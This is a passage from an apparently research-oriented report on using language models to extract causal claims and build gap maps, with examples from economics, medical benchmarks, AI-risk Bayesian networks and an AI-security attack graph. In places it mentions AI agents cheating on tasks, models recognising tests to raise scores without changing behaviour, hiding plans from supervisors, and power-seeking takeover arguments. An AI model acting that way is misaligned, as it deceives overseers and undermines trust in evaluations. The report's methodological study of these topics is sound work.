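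Goldsmith-Pinkham's results also show that the share of papers counted depends on which designs are on the list. Including difference-in-differences raises the share of papers that mention a qualifying method by roughly 55 per cent in finance and 30 per cent in applied microeconomics. If those percentages apply to 2024, leaving it out would reduce the shares for that year to about 30 per cent in finance and 48 per cent in applied microeconomics, making finance look further behind.

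### Finding pairs that economists have not linked

Garg and Fetzer also measure whether a paper connects concepts that earlier research had seldom connected, which they call gap filling. This is close to finding the nearly empty cells of a gap map. The JEL codes already existed, so nobody had to choose rows and columns, and the model could compare each paper with the literature of its time.

In the first version of the study, papers that filled such gaps were more likely to appear in one of the five leading economics journals, mainly when a causal design supported the new link, but they did not consistently attract more citations. Journal editors may value new connections that other researchers have little use for, or good researchers may be more likely both to attempt new connections and to publish in leading journals. The analysis finds associations, so by Garg and Fetzer's own standard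 it does not support a causal claim about how to get published.

An empty pair is weaker evidence of a research gap here than in a map that experts designed. JEL codes cover all of economics, including its history and mathematical methods, and most pairs of codes do not make a sensible question. Other pairs may look empty because the model matched a phrase to a neighbouring code, or because only one of the three summaries mentioned the claim.

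A graph can suggest research questions that a simple count of papers would miss. If many papers link tariffs to imported inputs and many others link imported inputs to wages, but none links tariffs directly to wages, then how tariffs affect wages is at least a plausible question to study. People who know the subject would still have to check whether economists had answered it under another code.

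### What AI safety would need

To build claim graphs from AI safety papers, a team would first need a replacement for the JEL codes. The field has several lists of risks, such as the 24 subdomains of the AI Risk Repository, but these mostly name harms. A claim graph also needs codes for causes, including types of training, prompt instructions, tool access and model size. It needs rules for synonyms and ambiguous terms too. "Reward hacking" and "specification gaming" often refer to the same behaviour, while "alignment" can refer to a training method, a property of a model or a whole research field.

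Fetzer and Garg's slides list separate labels for the concept researchers claim to study and for what they measured, which would be especially useful here. Researchers might claim that a training method reduces deception when their experiment measured the share of false answers on one benchmark. A graph with only the first label would put their paper beside studies of models that hide their plans from a supervisor.

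The list of designs would need more thought than the vocabulary. If the team kept the economists' list, a model might label most experiments on AI as unsupported, because the researchers seldom use terms such as "randomised controlled trial" or "difference-in-differences". If it accepted anything called an experiment, nearly every benchmark result would qualify. A usable list could look like this:

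| Design | Could it support a causal claim? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same model and task, with one change to what the model sees | Yes, for that model and setting | Vaid's agents with and without a notice that an audit had reversed an earlier approval |
| Copies of one model that receive training differing in one respect | Yes, ideally after several training runs | Training examples with and without reasons for behaving well |
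| A change to one internal part of a model | Yes, for the effect of that change | Altering a part that may store a fact |
| Random assignment of a safeguard to users | Yes, for those users and that product | A new filter for half of an app's users |
| An accidental change during training | Sometimes, if nothing else changed | Google's mistaken penalty on written reasoning |
| A comparison of different companies' models | No, because the models differ in many ways | Gray Swan's rates of cheating |

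For the second row, coders would need to record the number of training runs as well as the number of test questions. An experimenter may test a trained model on thousands of questions and report a very precise result, even though the model was trained only once. Another run with a different random starting point might produce a model that behaves differently.

The rule of reading only the first 30 pages would also have to be dropped, because the whole alignment assessment in Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon comes after page 30.

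Even a good experiment on one model may be labelled too generously. A paper can show that a warning reduces cheating in one OpenAI model and then state in its abstract that warnings reduce cheating in AI agents. The experiment supports only the narrower claim. Fetzer's comparison of what a paper claims with what it supports with evidence would help if each arrow listed the models tested.

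## Tests of whether models find the causal relations in a text

Garg and Fetzer could not count the claims their model had missed, because nobody had listed every causal claim in the papers. To measure both missed and wrong relations, researchers need texts in which people have already identified the causal relations. Tests built on such texts exist for academic papers and medical abstracts, but none covers AI safety research.

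### Causal diagrams from 292 academic papers

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (Saklad, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) describes ReCITE, a benchmark built from papers that contain a causal loop diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and often form loops. The benchmark first appeared in a 2025 preprint. The researchers searched two open-access publishers, found 646 papers and kept the 292 with one main causal diagram. Economics students copied each diagram into a list of arrows. A second person also copied 37 of the diagrams, with 879 arrows in all, and the two versions differed by only 27 arrows.

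Each model received a paper's text without the diagram and had to reconstruct the diagram. The researchers removed passages that revealed the answer, such as tables listing the arrows, and gave the model the number of concepts in the diagram. The average diagram had 25 concepts and 37 arrows.

Another model, DeepSeek v3.2, judged the results. For precision, it gave credit for an arrow if either the diagram or the text supported it, even in different words. For recall, it checked how many of the diagram's arrows the model had found, and gave more weight to the central ones. The main measure was F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) and is high only when both are high:

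F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average F1, at 0.535, ahead of GPT 5.2 (0.510) and Gemini 3 Pro (0.501). Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, had the lowest of the ten, at 0.295. These scores count concepts as well as arrows. For arrows alone, Claude's results depended heavily on the scoring:

| How the researchers scored Claude Opus 4.5's arrows | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
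| Credit for support in the diagram or the text, with central arrows weighted more | 85.3% | 30.5% |
| Credit only for arrows in the diagram, all weighted equally | 35.0% | 28.3% |
| Names of all the concepts supplied, credit only for arrows in the diagram | 58.2% | 53.6% |

The judge found support in the text for 88 per cent of Claude's arrows, so the drop in precision from 85 to 35 per cent does not mean that Claude invented most of them. A paper usually makes many causal statements that do not appear in its diagram, and the stricter scoring counts an arrow based on one of those as an error.

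The low recall is more worrying, although part of it comes from the test. On average, 12 per cent of the concepts in a paper's diagram were not mentioned in its text, even indirectly. If those concepts were spread evenly, the text would mention both of the concepts an arrow connects for only about 77 per cent of arrows (0.88²). A model that found every relation in the text would then miss nearly a quarter of the arrows, but Claude missed about 70 per cent.

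Models scored about half as well on papers that mentioned the fewest of their diagram's concepts as on papers that mentioned the most. A paper's length and field made little difference.

Giving Claude the names of the concepts may have nearly doubled its F1 on arrows alone, from 0.297 under strict scoring to 0.551. The size of the gain is uncertain because the two scores come from different matching methods. Saklad and colleagues instead compare 0.551 with 0.535, a score that also includes concepts, and conclude from the small difference that the models' main weakness is causal reasoning. A large gain would be good news for map-makers, who give a model a fixed list of rows and columns, so it does not have to guess how an author would divide up the subject.

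The benchmark also lacks a human score for all 292 diagrams, although one economist reconstructed part of one diagram well.

### Marked and unmarked relations in medical abstracts

Some texts state a causal relation with a word such as "because" or "causes", and others leave the reader to infer it. *PubMedCausal* (Kunle-John, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested models on both kinds. Annotators read 30,000 short passages from medical abstracts and found at least one causal relation in 3,945 of them. They recorded a relation only if the passage asserted it. They included "Exercise reduced mortality risk", but excluded a statement that hypertension "may increase" the risk of stroke, as well as passages that reported only an association.

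The researchers tested models on two tasks. One was detection, in which a model only had to decide whether a passage contained a causal relation. PubMedBERT, a language model trained on medical papers, did best at this after the researchers fine-tuned it (trained it further) on half of the labelled passages. It answers only yes or no, and cannot write out the cause and the effect. It detected 84.4 per cent of the passages with at least one explicitly marked relation (1,210 of 1,433), but only 49.6 per cent of those whose relations were all implicit (267 of 538).

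Generative models, which write text and could build a claim graph, were much worse at detecting causal relations. The best of them, Llama 3.3 70B, worked from instructions alone. At the rates in the study, about 131 of every 1,000 passages would contain a causal relation. PubMedBERT would find 99 of these and wrongly flag 37 other passages, while Llama would find 84 and wrongly flag about 195.

PubMedBERT had an advantage because it had learned the annotators' habits from 15,000 examples. Those habits were hard to put into rules. Two annotators agreed on 90 per cent of passages before settling their differences, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.48. A team mapping AI safety probably wouldn't have thousands of labelled passages for training.

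In the extraction task, generative models had to write out the cause and effect in passages that contained a causal relation. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B did best, with an F1 of 0.68 when a close match in meaning was enough and 0.24 when the wording had to be identical. Its most common error was to get only the cause or only the effect right.

AI safety papers could be harder for models than the test passages in two respects. The researchers removed every passage that contained a number, so the test included no numerical results. Only 202 of the 6,491 relations ran across sentences, too few to measure how well models handle them. A paper that describes a safeguard in one sentence and reports its effect in the next would contain this kind of relation.

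Causal words can also mislead a model. *Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts* (Anuyah, Shajee-Mohan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open models on material from 12 datasets. Its tests of explicit relations included decoys, such as "The cause of the rash is unknown". In single sentences, the best detector scored 48 per cent when causal words were present and 66 per cent when they were absent, the reverse of the pattern in PubMedCausal. The decoys probably explain the difference. AI safety papers contain many similar sentences, because researchers often write about what might cause a failure without testing it.

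That model's average score across all the detection tests was 49.6 per cent, but it scored only 2.5 per cent on extraction, where the best model reached 47.1 per cent. A team therefore cannot choose a model for extraction based on how well it detects causal passages.

### Four errors in one sentence

A model could make four kinds of error with this invented sentence from an AI safety paper: "Adding a warning to the prompt reduced cheating, which left more tasks unfinished, and agents that wrote longer plans also cheated less."

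The sentence states two causal relations, from the warning to cheating and from cheating to unfinished tasks. It also reports a correlation between longer plans and less cheating.

| Error | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Missed relation | Records warning → cheating, but leaves out cheating → unfinished tasks |
| Reversed direction | Records cheating → warning |
| Wrong endpoint | Records warning → length of plans |
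| Correlation recorded as cause | Records length of plans → cheating |

Longer plans might reduce cheating, but the agents that wrote them might have had easier tasks. To find out, the researchers would have to assign plan lengths at random, as they presumably did with the warning.

A single error can lower both precision and recall. If a model extracts "warning → length of plans" instead of "warning → cheating", it adds a false relation and misses a true one.

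Reversals seem to be the rarest of the four errors. In ReCITE, they made up at most 1.1 per cent of the arrows any model proposed, or between 2 and 5 per cent of those linking the right two concepts. Missed relations were far more common in that test, and wrong endpoints were the main problem in PubMedCausal. Neither study reports how often models turned a correlation into a cause. Llama's many false alarms in PubMedCausal probably include such cases, along with causal claims that were only speculative or were denied.

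Some apparent errors are errors only under certain annotation rules. For example, a model might record warning → unfinished tasks, skipping the step in between. PubMedCausal's annotators did not accept such shortcuts unless the text supported them directly, but a reader who wants to know the side effects of warnings might find this one useful. A team would need to decide whether to accept shortcuts before scoring a model.

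### Asking a model for papers from memory

In all these tests, the model was given the text. People also ask models, without supplying a text, whether one thing causes another and which papers show it. *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (Ahmed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 17 medical hypotheses, such as that diabetes causes renal disease. Clinicians had judged 11 of the hypotheses to be supported and six not. A model that answered yes had to name three papers and give a link, the abstract and a supporting quotation for each.

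Most of the models accepted too many hypotheses. Seven of the eight accepted all 11 supported hypotheses, but no model rejected more than three of the six unsupported ones. Five models got 12 of the 17 right, one more than they would have by accepting every hypothesis.

The papers the models named were much less reliable than their answers. Of the 369 papers, 103 existed, and 67 of those supported the hypothesis. Only nine of the quotations from real papers were exact and supported the claim. Gemini Pro did best, with 28 real papers out of 48, while none of the 46 papers Mistral named existed.

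To recall a paper, a model has to reproduce details it may have seen only a few times in training, and it can easily produce a plausible title that belongs to no paper. A model extracting a claim from a supplied document can copy the wording, as Codex and Claude Code did without error in the meteorology test. Those tools were also newer than most of the models in the medical study, so the difference between the tasks may not explain the whole gap between the results.

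Some of the eight models may have searched the web. Ahmed and colleagues asked each one whether it had, but a model's answer to this question can be wrong. DeepSeek-R1 answered that it had not, and it named 26 real papers, nearly as many as Gemini Pro.

A team building a gap map should therefore search databases for documents and use a model only to read them, not to list the studies in a cell from memory. The model could invent a paper, which would make an empty cell look full, and its failure to recall any studies would not show that none exist.

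### Two per cent wrong, and an unknown number missed

Language models can extract claims from a supplied document very accurately. *NSF-Scify* (Rao, You and colleagues, 2025) used them to extract claims from the abstracts of grants awarded by the US National Science Foundation. In the samples checked, 2.1 per cent of the claims from Claude 3.5 Sonnet were wrong, compared with 2.6 per cent of those from Mistral-7B, a smaller model fine-tuned for the task.

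This task was easier than ReCITE's because the abstracts are short and any statement presented as true could count as a claim, whether or not it was about a cause. Even so, some of Mistral's mistakes would matter in a causal database. The most common were overconfidence and overgeneralisation. For example, one abstract listed research areas that the work would "probably" cover, and Mistral omitted that word.

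The error rate covers only the claims Claude extracted, so it doesn't measure how many Claude missed. Claude extracted about seven claims per grant. At an error rate of 2 per cent, recall would be 98 per cent if each abstract contained seven claims, but 49 per cent if each contained 14.

To estimate recall, Rao and colleagues had GPT-4o look for claims that Claude had missed in 120 abstracts, and people checked its work on 20 of those abstracts. Recall was lower than precision in every field. True recall may be even lower, because claims that both models missed were not counted. A safer check would be to have people list the claims in a sample of documents before seeing the model's output.

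The error rate also depends on what the researchers compare the claims with. When they scored the fine-tuned Mistral model against Claude's lists instead of the abstracts, its precision was only 75 per cent. The abstracts presumably supported many of the unmatched claims that were missing from Claude's lists, like the ReCITE arrows that the text supported but the diagram omitted.

### Older models and newer ones

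Most of these results come from models that are no longer the strongest, so the scores probably understate what current models can do. ReCITE's best models date from late 2025. PubMedCausal's generative models were all open, with at most 70 billion parameters. The medical hypothesis study included GPT-4o, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is from 2024.

Tan, D'Souza and Auer (2026), in *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, tested newer commercial and open models on full papers from five fields. The models had to extract single facts, such as where a study took place, and complete records that linked two variables to the statistical method, the conditions and the effect size. They did much better on the single facts than on the linked records. Larger models improved unevenly and still had this weakness.

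The records in this test described statistical associations, so the results do not show how often newer models mistake a correlation for a cause. They suggest that wrong endpoints will remain a problem, because a model can find every variable in a paper and still link the wrong two. This error would be more likely in a paper like Vaid's, whose experiments share many variables.

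## Causal graphs extracted from AI risk and AI security writing

Researchers have used language models to build causal graphs from writing about AI. In a master's thesis, Valentin Meyer turned arguments about catastrophic risk into networks of causes with probabilities, where the links record what an author believes. Another team turned 780 papers on AI security into a graph of attacks and defences, where the links record what the papers report.

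### From an argument to a network

The *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) used a literature review and discussions with experts to map the main hypotheses and disagreements in debates about catastrophic risk. Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, wanted to speed up this manual work with AMTAIR, a program that uses a language model to build such a map from a single text.

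The map is a Bayesian network. Each node is a claim that may be true or false, and each arrow runs from a cause to an effect. Each node also has a table that gives the claim's probability for every combination of its causes being true or false, so a node with three causes needs eight probabilities.

The thesis chapter *AMTAIR* divides the process into five stages. The program first cleans up the document and selects the passages that contain arguments. A language model then extracts the causes and effects, and people can correct the links between them before the model extracts their probabilities. The program converts the result into a table and checks it, builds the network, and draws an interactive diagram.

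One of Meyer's examples is a passage of three sentences. It argues that developing artificial general intelligence will likely lead to rapid self-improvement, that this "intelligence explosion" could produce systems that seek resources and try to preserve themselves, and that such power-seeking threatens humanity's existence unless people have solved alignment. AMTAIR turns the passage into this chain:

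AGI development → intelligence explosion → power-seeking behaviour → existential risk

The chain leaves out the condition about alignment, which someone looking for a way to reduce the risk would most want to see. It also uses the same arrow for "will likely lead to" and "could result in", a difference the probabilities are supposed to show. In Meyer's sample output, existential risk has a probability of 65 per cent if power-seeking occurs and 0.1 per cent if it does not, but neither number is in the passage.

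Meyer's main test used a long argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith that power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The resulting network has 23 nodes and 29 arrows, and the program generated more than 100 questions about their probabilities. Another chapter, *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, lists Carlsmith's own estimates for six premises. The language model was prompted to estimate the probabilities, so it probably supplied most of the others.

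An arrow in such a network records an author's belief, and its probability is often a language model's estimate of how strongly the author holds that belief. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which describes later work in the MTAIR project, reports extreme variation in experts' beliefs and describes their estimates as poorly calibrated.

Some arrows connect what is effectively a single event rather than a cause and its effect. In the Carlsmith network, humanity's disempowerment is certain if AI systems seek power on a large scale and impossible if they do not. AMTAIR also cannot represent feedback directly, because a Bayesian network cannot contain loops. If two countries each speed up AI development because the other does, someone has to cut the loop or divide it into periods first.

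### Validation without an accuracy figure

Meyer asked two people with experience in formal logic to independently extract the argument from a paper about near-term AI and existential risk, to check whether their results would match. According to the appendix *Bucknall Case Study*, they found the same main pathways, but their probabilities differed by 20 to 30 percentage points. They also struggled to separate causes from definitions. For example, AI surveillance might help cause a stable repressive regime, or it might be part of what it means for a regime to be repressive.

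These results measure agreement between people. Meyer does not report what share of the people's arrows AMTAIR found, and the appendix discusses only how the program "would" handle the paper. The thesis mentions structural accuracy of 70 to 80 per cent only as a level at which the program would be useful. For the Carlsmith network, Meyer reports high agreement between the program and people on the core relationships but gives no numbers. The program's clearest advantage is speed, since people needed four to six hours for a paper that it processed in under two minutes.

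Another appendix, *The Validation Frontier*, points out that experts can reasonably disagree about the structure of an argument, so there is no single correct extraction. That makes accuracy harder to define, but Meyer could still have measured whether AMTAIR's extractions differ from people's more than people's differ from each other.

Some errors are visible without reading the source text. In the Carlsmith network, disempowerment has a probability of 20.8 per cent, and catastrophe has a probability of 95 per cent if disempowerment happens and zero if it does not. The overall probability of catastrophe should therefore be 19.8 per cent (0.208 × 0.95), but the listed figure is 5 per cent. In a practice network about rain, a sprinkler and wet grass, two values seem to have been swapped. The network lists 32 per cent for wet grass and 45 per cent for the sprinkler, but its other probabilities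 imply about 45 per cent for the grass and 32 per cent for the sprinkler (0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.4). A program could detect both errors.

Meyer also uses the Carlsmith network to estimate how much existential risk would fall if regulators required safety certification. Meyer assumes that the requirement would cut the chance that a company deploys a misaligned system from 70 per cent to between 10 and 20 per cent, a relative reduction of 71 to 86 per cent. Existential risk would then fall from about 5 per cent to 1.2 per cent, a relative reduction of 76 per cent. The calculation makes the assumption easy to inspect but adds no evidence that certification works.

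### Attacks and defences in 780 papers

*A domain-specific knowledge graph for reasoning over AI security threats and defenses* (2026) describes a narrower graph, which covers attacks on AI models and defences against them. A knowledge graph is a database of things joined by labelled relations. Here the labels come from a fixed list, and a typical entry would use "mitigates" to link a defence to an attack.

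The program accepts a relation only if it can attach a supporting word-for-word quotation from the paper. If one paper reports that a defence mitigates an attack and another reports that the attack bypasses the defence, the graph keeps both claims with their quotations.

Experts judged 600 candidate relations. The program's precision was 92 per cent and its F1 was 0.84, which implies a recall of about 77 per cent (0.84 × 0.92 / (2 × 0.92 − 0.84)). True recall is probably lower, because the candidates were pooled, presumably from the methods under comparison, so a relation that every method missed would not be counted as a miss. A rival method that used structured prompts reached an F1 of 0.83, so the new program's main benefit is that readers can check its output.

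In the finished graph, 73 per cent of attacks have at least one defence that a quotation supports and no other claim contradicts. In randomised graphs with the same kinds of nodes, 56 to 60 per cent did. The other 27 per cent of attacks in the finished graph are candidates for further research, though some may only look undefended because the program missed a paper's claim.

The 27 per cent counted as uncovered also combines attacks that nobody has tried to stop with attacks that have beaten every defence. Researchers know far more about the second kind, so a funder would need to see how many defences people had tried against each attack.

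The 73 per cent figure needs even more caution. A defence can be uncontested because it has survived many attempts to break it, or because nobody has tried. A new defence can count as soon as its inventors publish it, based on their own tests. If another team then finds a way around it, coverage may fall even though researchers have learned something. The graph would be much more useful for finding gaps if it recorded how many independent attempts there have been to break each defence.

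### The limits of a quotation

Requiring a quotation largely prevents invented claims, because a program can confirm that the quoted sentence appears in the document. A reader can also judge most links from the quotation without opening the paper.

A genuine quotation can still support a misleading link. Suppose a paper contains the sentence "Our filter blocked 95 per cent of attacks." A model could correctly quote it as evidence that the filter mitigates the attack, but the same paper might later report that attackers who knew about the filter got past it easily. The sentence might also summarise somebody else's experiment, or the experiment might have used only weak attacks. Al Kalbani and colleagues found that tools could copy quotations perfectly and still be wrong about how an article used a term.

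Requiring a supporting quotation for each extracted claim does not reveal omissions either, and a strict requirement can lower recall by excluding findings that appear only in a chart or are spread over several sentences.

A team could ask for a second quotation stating the main limitation of each result. *Analysis of results in the ML research field* tested how well a language model extracts limitations from machine learning papers. When limitations were explicit, recall was 91 per cent and precision was 71 per cent. In papers with no section on limitations, recall was 71 per cent and precision was 69 per cent, partly because nearby sentences about future work interfered with extraction. The second quotation would help, but its absence would not mean that the result had no important limitations.

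### Two positive links and no effect

Suppose one paper finds that a training method raises scores on a safety test, and another finds that higher scores reduce harm when people use the model. A claim graph would contain a path from the training method to less harm. But the method may have no effect on harm, even if both papers' experiments are excellent.

In this invented example, the training raises scores in only half of all models. Scores affect harm only in the other half, where higher scores reduce it.

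| | Effect of training on the test score | Effect of one extra point on harmful incidents per 10,000 conversations | Effect of training on incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the models | +20 points | 0 | 0 |
| The other half | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Average | +10 points | −0.2 | 0 |

The true effect is zero in every model, but multiplying the two averages gives a predicted drop of two incidents per 10,000 conversations (10 × −0.2).

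The mistake is to treat the average of a product as the product of the averages. If *a* is the effect of training on the score and *b* is the effect of a point on harm, then:

average of *ab* = (average of *a*) × (average of *b*) + covariance of *a* and *b*

The covariance measures whether models with a large *a* also tend to have a large *b*. Here it is +2, which cancels the expected −2. If both effects had occurred in the same half of the models, the two averages would have been unchanged, but the training would have prevented four incidents (half of 20 × −0.4). Separate studies of the two links cannot distinguish these cases, because neither measures both effects in the same models.

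This pattern is plausible in AI safety. Some models may learn to recognise a test from training that resembles it, and their scores would then rise without any change in how they treat users. Kutasov and colleagues saw part of this when they trained on dilemmas that resembled their test. In models that do not recognise the test, the score may still be a good guide to harm, but the same training may barely change it.

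How researchers change the score also matters, even within one model. An experiment might show that adding a filter raises the score and reduces harm, but the filter could reduce harm directly, so training the model to the same score might not have the same effect. Often there would be no experiment, only a comparison in which models with higher scores cause less harm, perhaps because their developers also monitor users more closely.

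TUM's *Uncertainty-aware Causal Structure Discovery from Fragmented Textual Knowledge (CausalMosaic)* describes a project to join causal claims from many publications in this way, producing Bayesian networks that support decisions. Such a network can be mathematically valid and still contain the false path above, unless its makers know how the two effects vary together.

An experiment that randomly assigned users to trained and untrained copies of a model would test the whole path and avoid the problem. A graph can show where no study connects the two ends of the path.

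### One experiment in several papers

A company may describe one experiment in a paper, a blog post and a system card, and other researchers may then repeat the result in their introductions. If a graph counts each document as separate evidence, one experiment can look like several.

Suppose the experiment's estimate is 1.5 standard errors from zero, which is not statistically significant. If an analyst pools five reports of the experiment as independent studies, the standard error shrinks by a factor of √5 and the estimate appears to be 3.4 standard errors from zero. Looking for identical numbers would not catch every duplicate. For example, a program could mistake the paper by Chen and colleagues and Anthropic's summary of it for two experiments because their figures for deception differ.

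*TRACE-CTI* (2026) offers a partial solution with a graph of reports on cyber-attacks. The graph links sentences in the reports to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. It stores the sentence, the result of each extraction run and the agreement between extraction set-ups as separate records. Five runs on one sentence are therefore still five extractions from the same evidence. Agreement between two set-ups makes it more likely that the extraction is correct, but not that the sentence is true.

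An AI safety graph would also need one record for each experiment, linked to every document about it. Coders could match documents by model, task and number of runs, and ask the researchers when unsure.

### Counting papers as votes

Vote counting is misleading even when every paper reports a different experiment, most obviously in security. Ten papers may show that a defence stops familiar attacks while one shows a reliable way around it. The count favours the defence ten to one, but anyone relying on the defence should worry that attackers will use the workaround.

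Counting studies can also become less accurate as research accumulates. Suppose a safeguard works, but each study is so small that it has only a 30 per cent chance of finding a significant benefit. A reader who follows the majority of 10 studies has about a 5 per cent chance of correctly concluding that the safeguard works. With 50 studies, that chance falls to about 0.1 per cent.

Unpublished studies can bias the count in the opposite direction. If 60 teams test a useless safeguard and each has a 1 in 20 chance of a false positive, about three will appear to succeed. If only those three publish, the graph will have three papers in favour of the safeguard and none against.

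### Finding disagreements and new hypotheses

People often build these graphs for more modest purposes than proving causation. Causal Map, a developer of causal-mapping software, uses language models to identify causal claims and then assesses the evidence for each link, without estimating the link's strength or modeling the whole system. Convergence Analysis published hand-drawn diagrams of paths to existential catastrophe, partly to draw attention to paths that readers may have neglected. Meyer argues in the thesis chapter *Discussion* that even a partly accurate model is better than relying on conflicting, unstated assumptions.

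That is a good reason to use a graph to find disagreements. If two authors reach different conclusions about certification, their networks may show that one expects companies to evade it and the other does not, and they can then discuss that point. But the difference has to be larger than the noise from extraction. Meyer's two readers differed by up to 30 points on the same text, so a 20-point gap between two authors could come entirely from how someone read their texts. It would be wise to ask the authors whether they accept their networks before comparing the networks.

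Using a graph to suggest hypotheses is also reasonable if someone will test them. In the security graph's own evaluation, which hid known defences and used the graph to recommend one for each attack, the first suggestion was correct for 39 per cent of attacks, about 20 percentage points higher than the best text-only method. That rate is far too low for choosing a defence to install, but it could save a researcher a lot of reading when deciding what to try next.

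*Mechanist* (2026) gives an AI research system a graph of about 13,000 papers and blog posts on how models work internally. Three people checked 100 of the graph's records and found more than 90 per cent of them accurate. A wrong record may lead the system to run a wasted experiment, but that experiment can also expose the mistake.

A decision made without further testing lacks that protection. A regulator who used Meyer's 1.2 per cent to justify a certification scheme would be relying on every probability in the network, including those a language model supplied. The regulator would first need evidence on whether certification changes what companies deploy and whether that change reduces harm.

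## How extraction errors change what a gap map shows

A language model's mistakes matter most in the cells of a gap map that should be nearly empty. Adding 40 papers by mistake would hardly change a cell that should hold 500, but it can make a neglected topic look well studied if its cell should hold only ten.

Let N be the number of papers in a map and n the number that belong in a particular cell. Let r be the model's recall and f its false-positive rate, the share of the other papers that it wrongly puts in the cell (1 minus specificity). On average, the cell will show this many papers:

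r × n + f × (N − n)

The first term is the number of papers the model correctly places in the cell, and the second is the number it places there by mistake. In a sparse cell, N − n is far larger than n, so the second term can exceed the first even when f is small.

### False clusters

Suppose a map covers 2,000 papers, 10 of which belong in a particular cell. A model assigns papers to that cell with a recall of 96.7 per cent and a specificity of 97.9 per cent, the rates otto-SR achieved when it screened medical records. On average, the model would find nearly all 10 papers but wrongly add 2.1 per cent of the other 1,990, or about 42. The cell would then show about 51 papers instead of 10.

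| Papers that belong in the cell | Papers shown, on average | Share that do not belong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | 100% |
| 10 | 51 | 81% |
| 50 | 89 | 46% |
| 200 | 231 | 16% |

A reader could hardly tell the empty cell from the one with ten papers, and neither would look like a gap.

To estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules, Pinterest has a language model label a sample of what they viewed. Its researchers use the same formula to calculate how labelling errors distort that estimate. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that if 0.1 per cent of views are violations, a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent makes about half of the detections false. Poor recall can at worst hide the few real violations, but false positives can far outnumber them. The team therefore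 adjusts its prompts mainly to reduce false positives, as long as recall stays acceptable.

*Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) gives a real example of a false cluster. A model labelled 12.8 per cent of 2,977 British police logs, or about 380, as showing signs of substance misuse. After people reviewed a sample of its labels, the researchers lowered the estimate to 5.0 per cent, or about 150.

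A false-positive rate of 2.1 per cent in every cell is probably too pessimistic for a whole map. In a grid of 100 cells, it would mean about two wrong entries per paper, but a model that assigns each paper to a single cell can make at most one. If the model were right 90 per cent of the time, it would make 200 wrong entries across 2,000 papers, or two per cell if they were spread evenly. Vague categories receive more than their share, however, as "governance failure" did in the AI Governance Map, so a false cluster of 42 papers is plausible in a few badly defined cells. Most other cells might gain only one or two papers, which is still enough to hide a primary gap.

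### False gaps

A cautious model makes the opposite error by missing information that is in the sources. Stewart-Evans (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet extract data from ten sources for a scoping review. More than 90 per cent of what it extracted was correct, but it found less than a quarter of the data it should have extracted. The test was very small and used an older model. Recall also varies widely in the simpler task of screening titles and abstracts. *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry* reports published estimates from about 46 to 98 per cent.

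If a model with recall r misses papers independently of one another and adds no wrong ones, a cell with two papers will look empty with probability (1 − r)². A map with 100 such cells would have about 4 false gaps at a recall of 80 per cent, and about 25 at a recall of 50 per cent.

A gap map's recall depends on every step, including the search. If the search finds 80 per cent of the papers on a topic and the model correctly places 80 per cent of those, the map contains 64 per cent of the topic's papers. A topic with two papers would then look empty 13 per cent of the time (0.36²).

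Misses are often not independent, because papers on the same narrow topic have a lot in common. Both might come from one team that writes "specification gaming" where the map's definition has "reward hacking". Both might be on a website that blocks automated requests, as one publisher's did in the meteorology test. If ρ is the correlation between the two misses, the probability that the model misses both papers is

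(1 − r)² + ρ × r × (1 − r)

At a recall of 80 per cent, the chance that the model misses both papers is 4 per cent if the misses are independent, 12 per cent if their correlation is 0.5, and 20 per cent if the model always finds both papers or neither.

### Correcting the count

A team that knows its model's error rates can work backwards from the number of papers shown. Dividing the first formula by N gives the share of papers that the map shows in a cell:

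observed share = recall × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978, and that Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

In the example, 51 of 2,000 papers is 2.55 per cent. The corrected share is (0.0255 + 0.979 − 1) / (0.967 + 0.979 − 1), or 0.48 per cent, which is about 10 papers.

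This works only if the team knows the specificity almost exactly. With the same 51 papers and a specificity of 98.5 per cent, the formula would give about 22 papers that belong in the cell. At 97.3 per cent, it would give minus 3, an impossible count, which means that errors alone could account for every paper shown.

Estimating the specificity precisely takes a lot of hand-coding. Suppose people code 500 similar papers that do not belong in the cell, and the model wrongly accepts 2.1 per cent of them. The 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.021 × 0.979 / 500), or about 1.3 percentage points. The false-positive rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.8 to 3.4 per cent, and the cell could hold between zero and about 36 papers. Narrowing the specificity even to the range used above, 97.3 to 98.5 per cent, would require hand-coding about 2,200 such papers, more than the map contains.

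Even if the error rates were known exactly, the corrected count would still be uncertain, because the number of false positives varies by chance. In the example, that number would usually fall between 29 and 54, which moves the corrected count by about 13 papers in either direction.

Edwards and colleagues give a medical example with the same weakness. Of 225 pregnant people who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3 per cent) tested positive. The correction lowers the estimate to 2.4 per cent, but the standard error is 3.7 points, so every positive result could have been false. About four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty about the test's specificity, which an earlier study had measured on only 32 people without HIV.

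The error rates also have to come from material similar to what is being mapped, so a team could not use otto-SR's error rates to correct a map of AI safety. Pinterest's team measures its error rates on items drawn in the same way as the items it counts.

### Combining model labels with hand-coded papers

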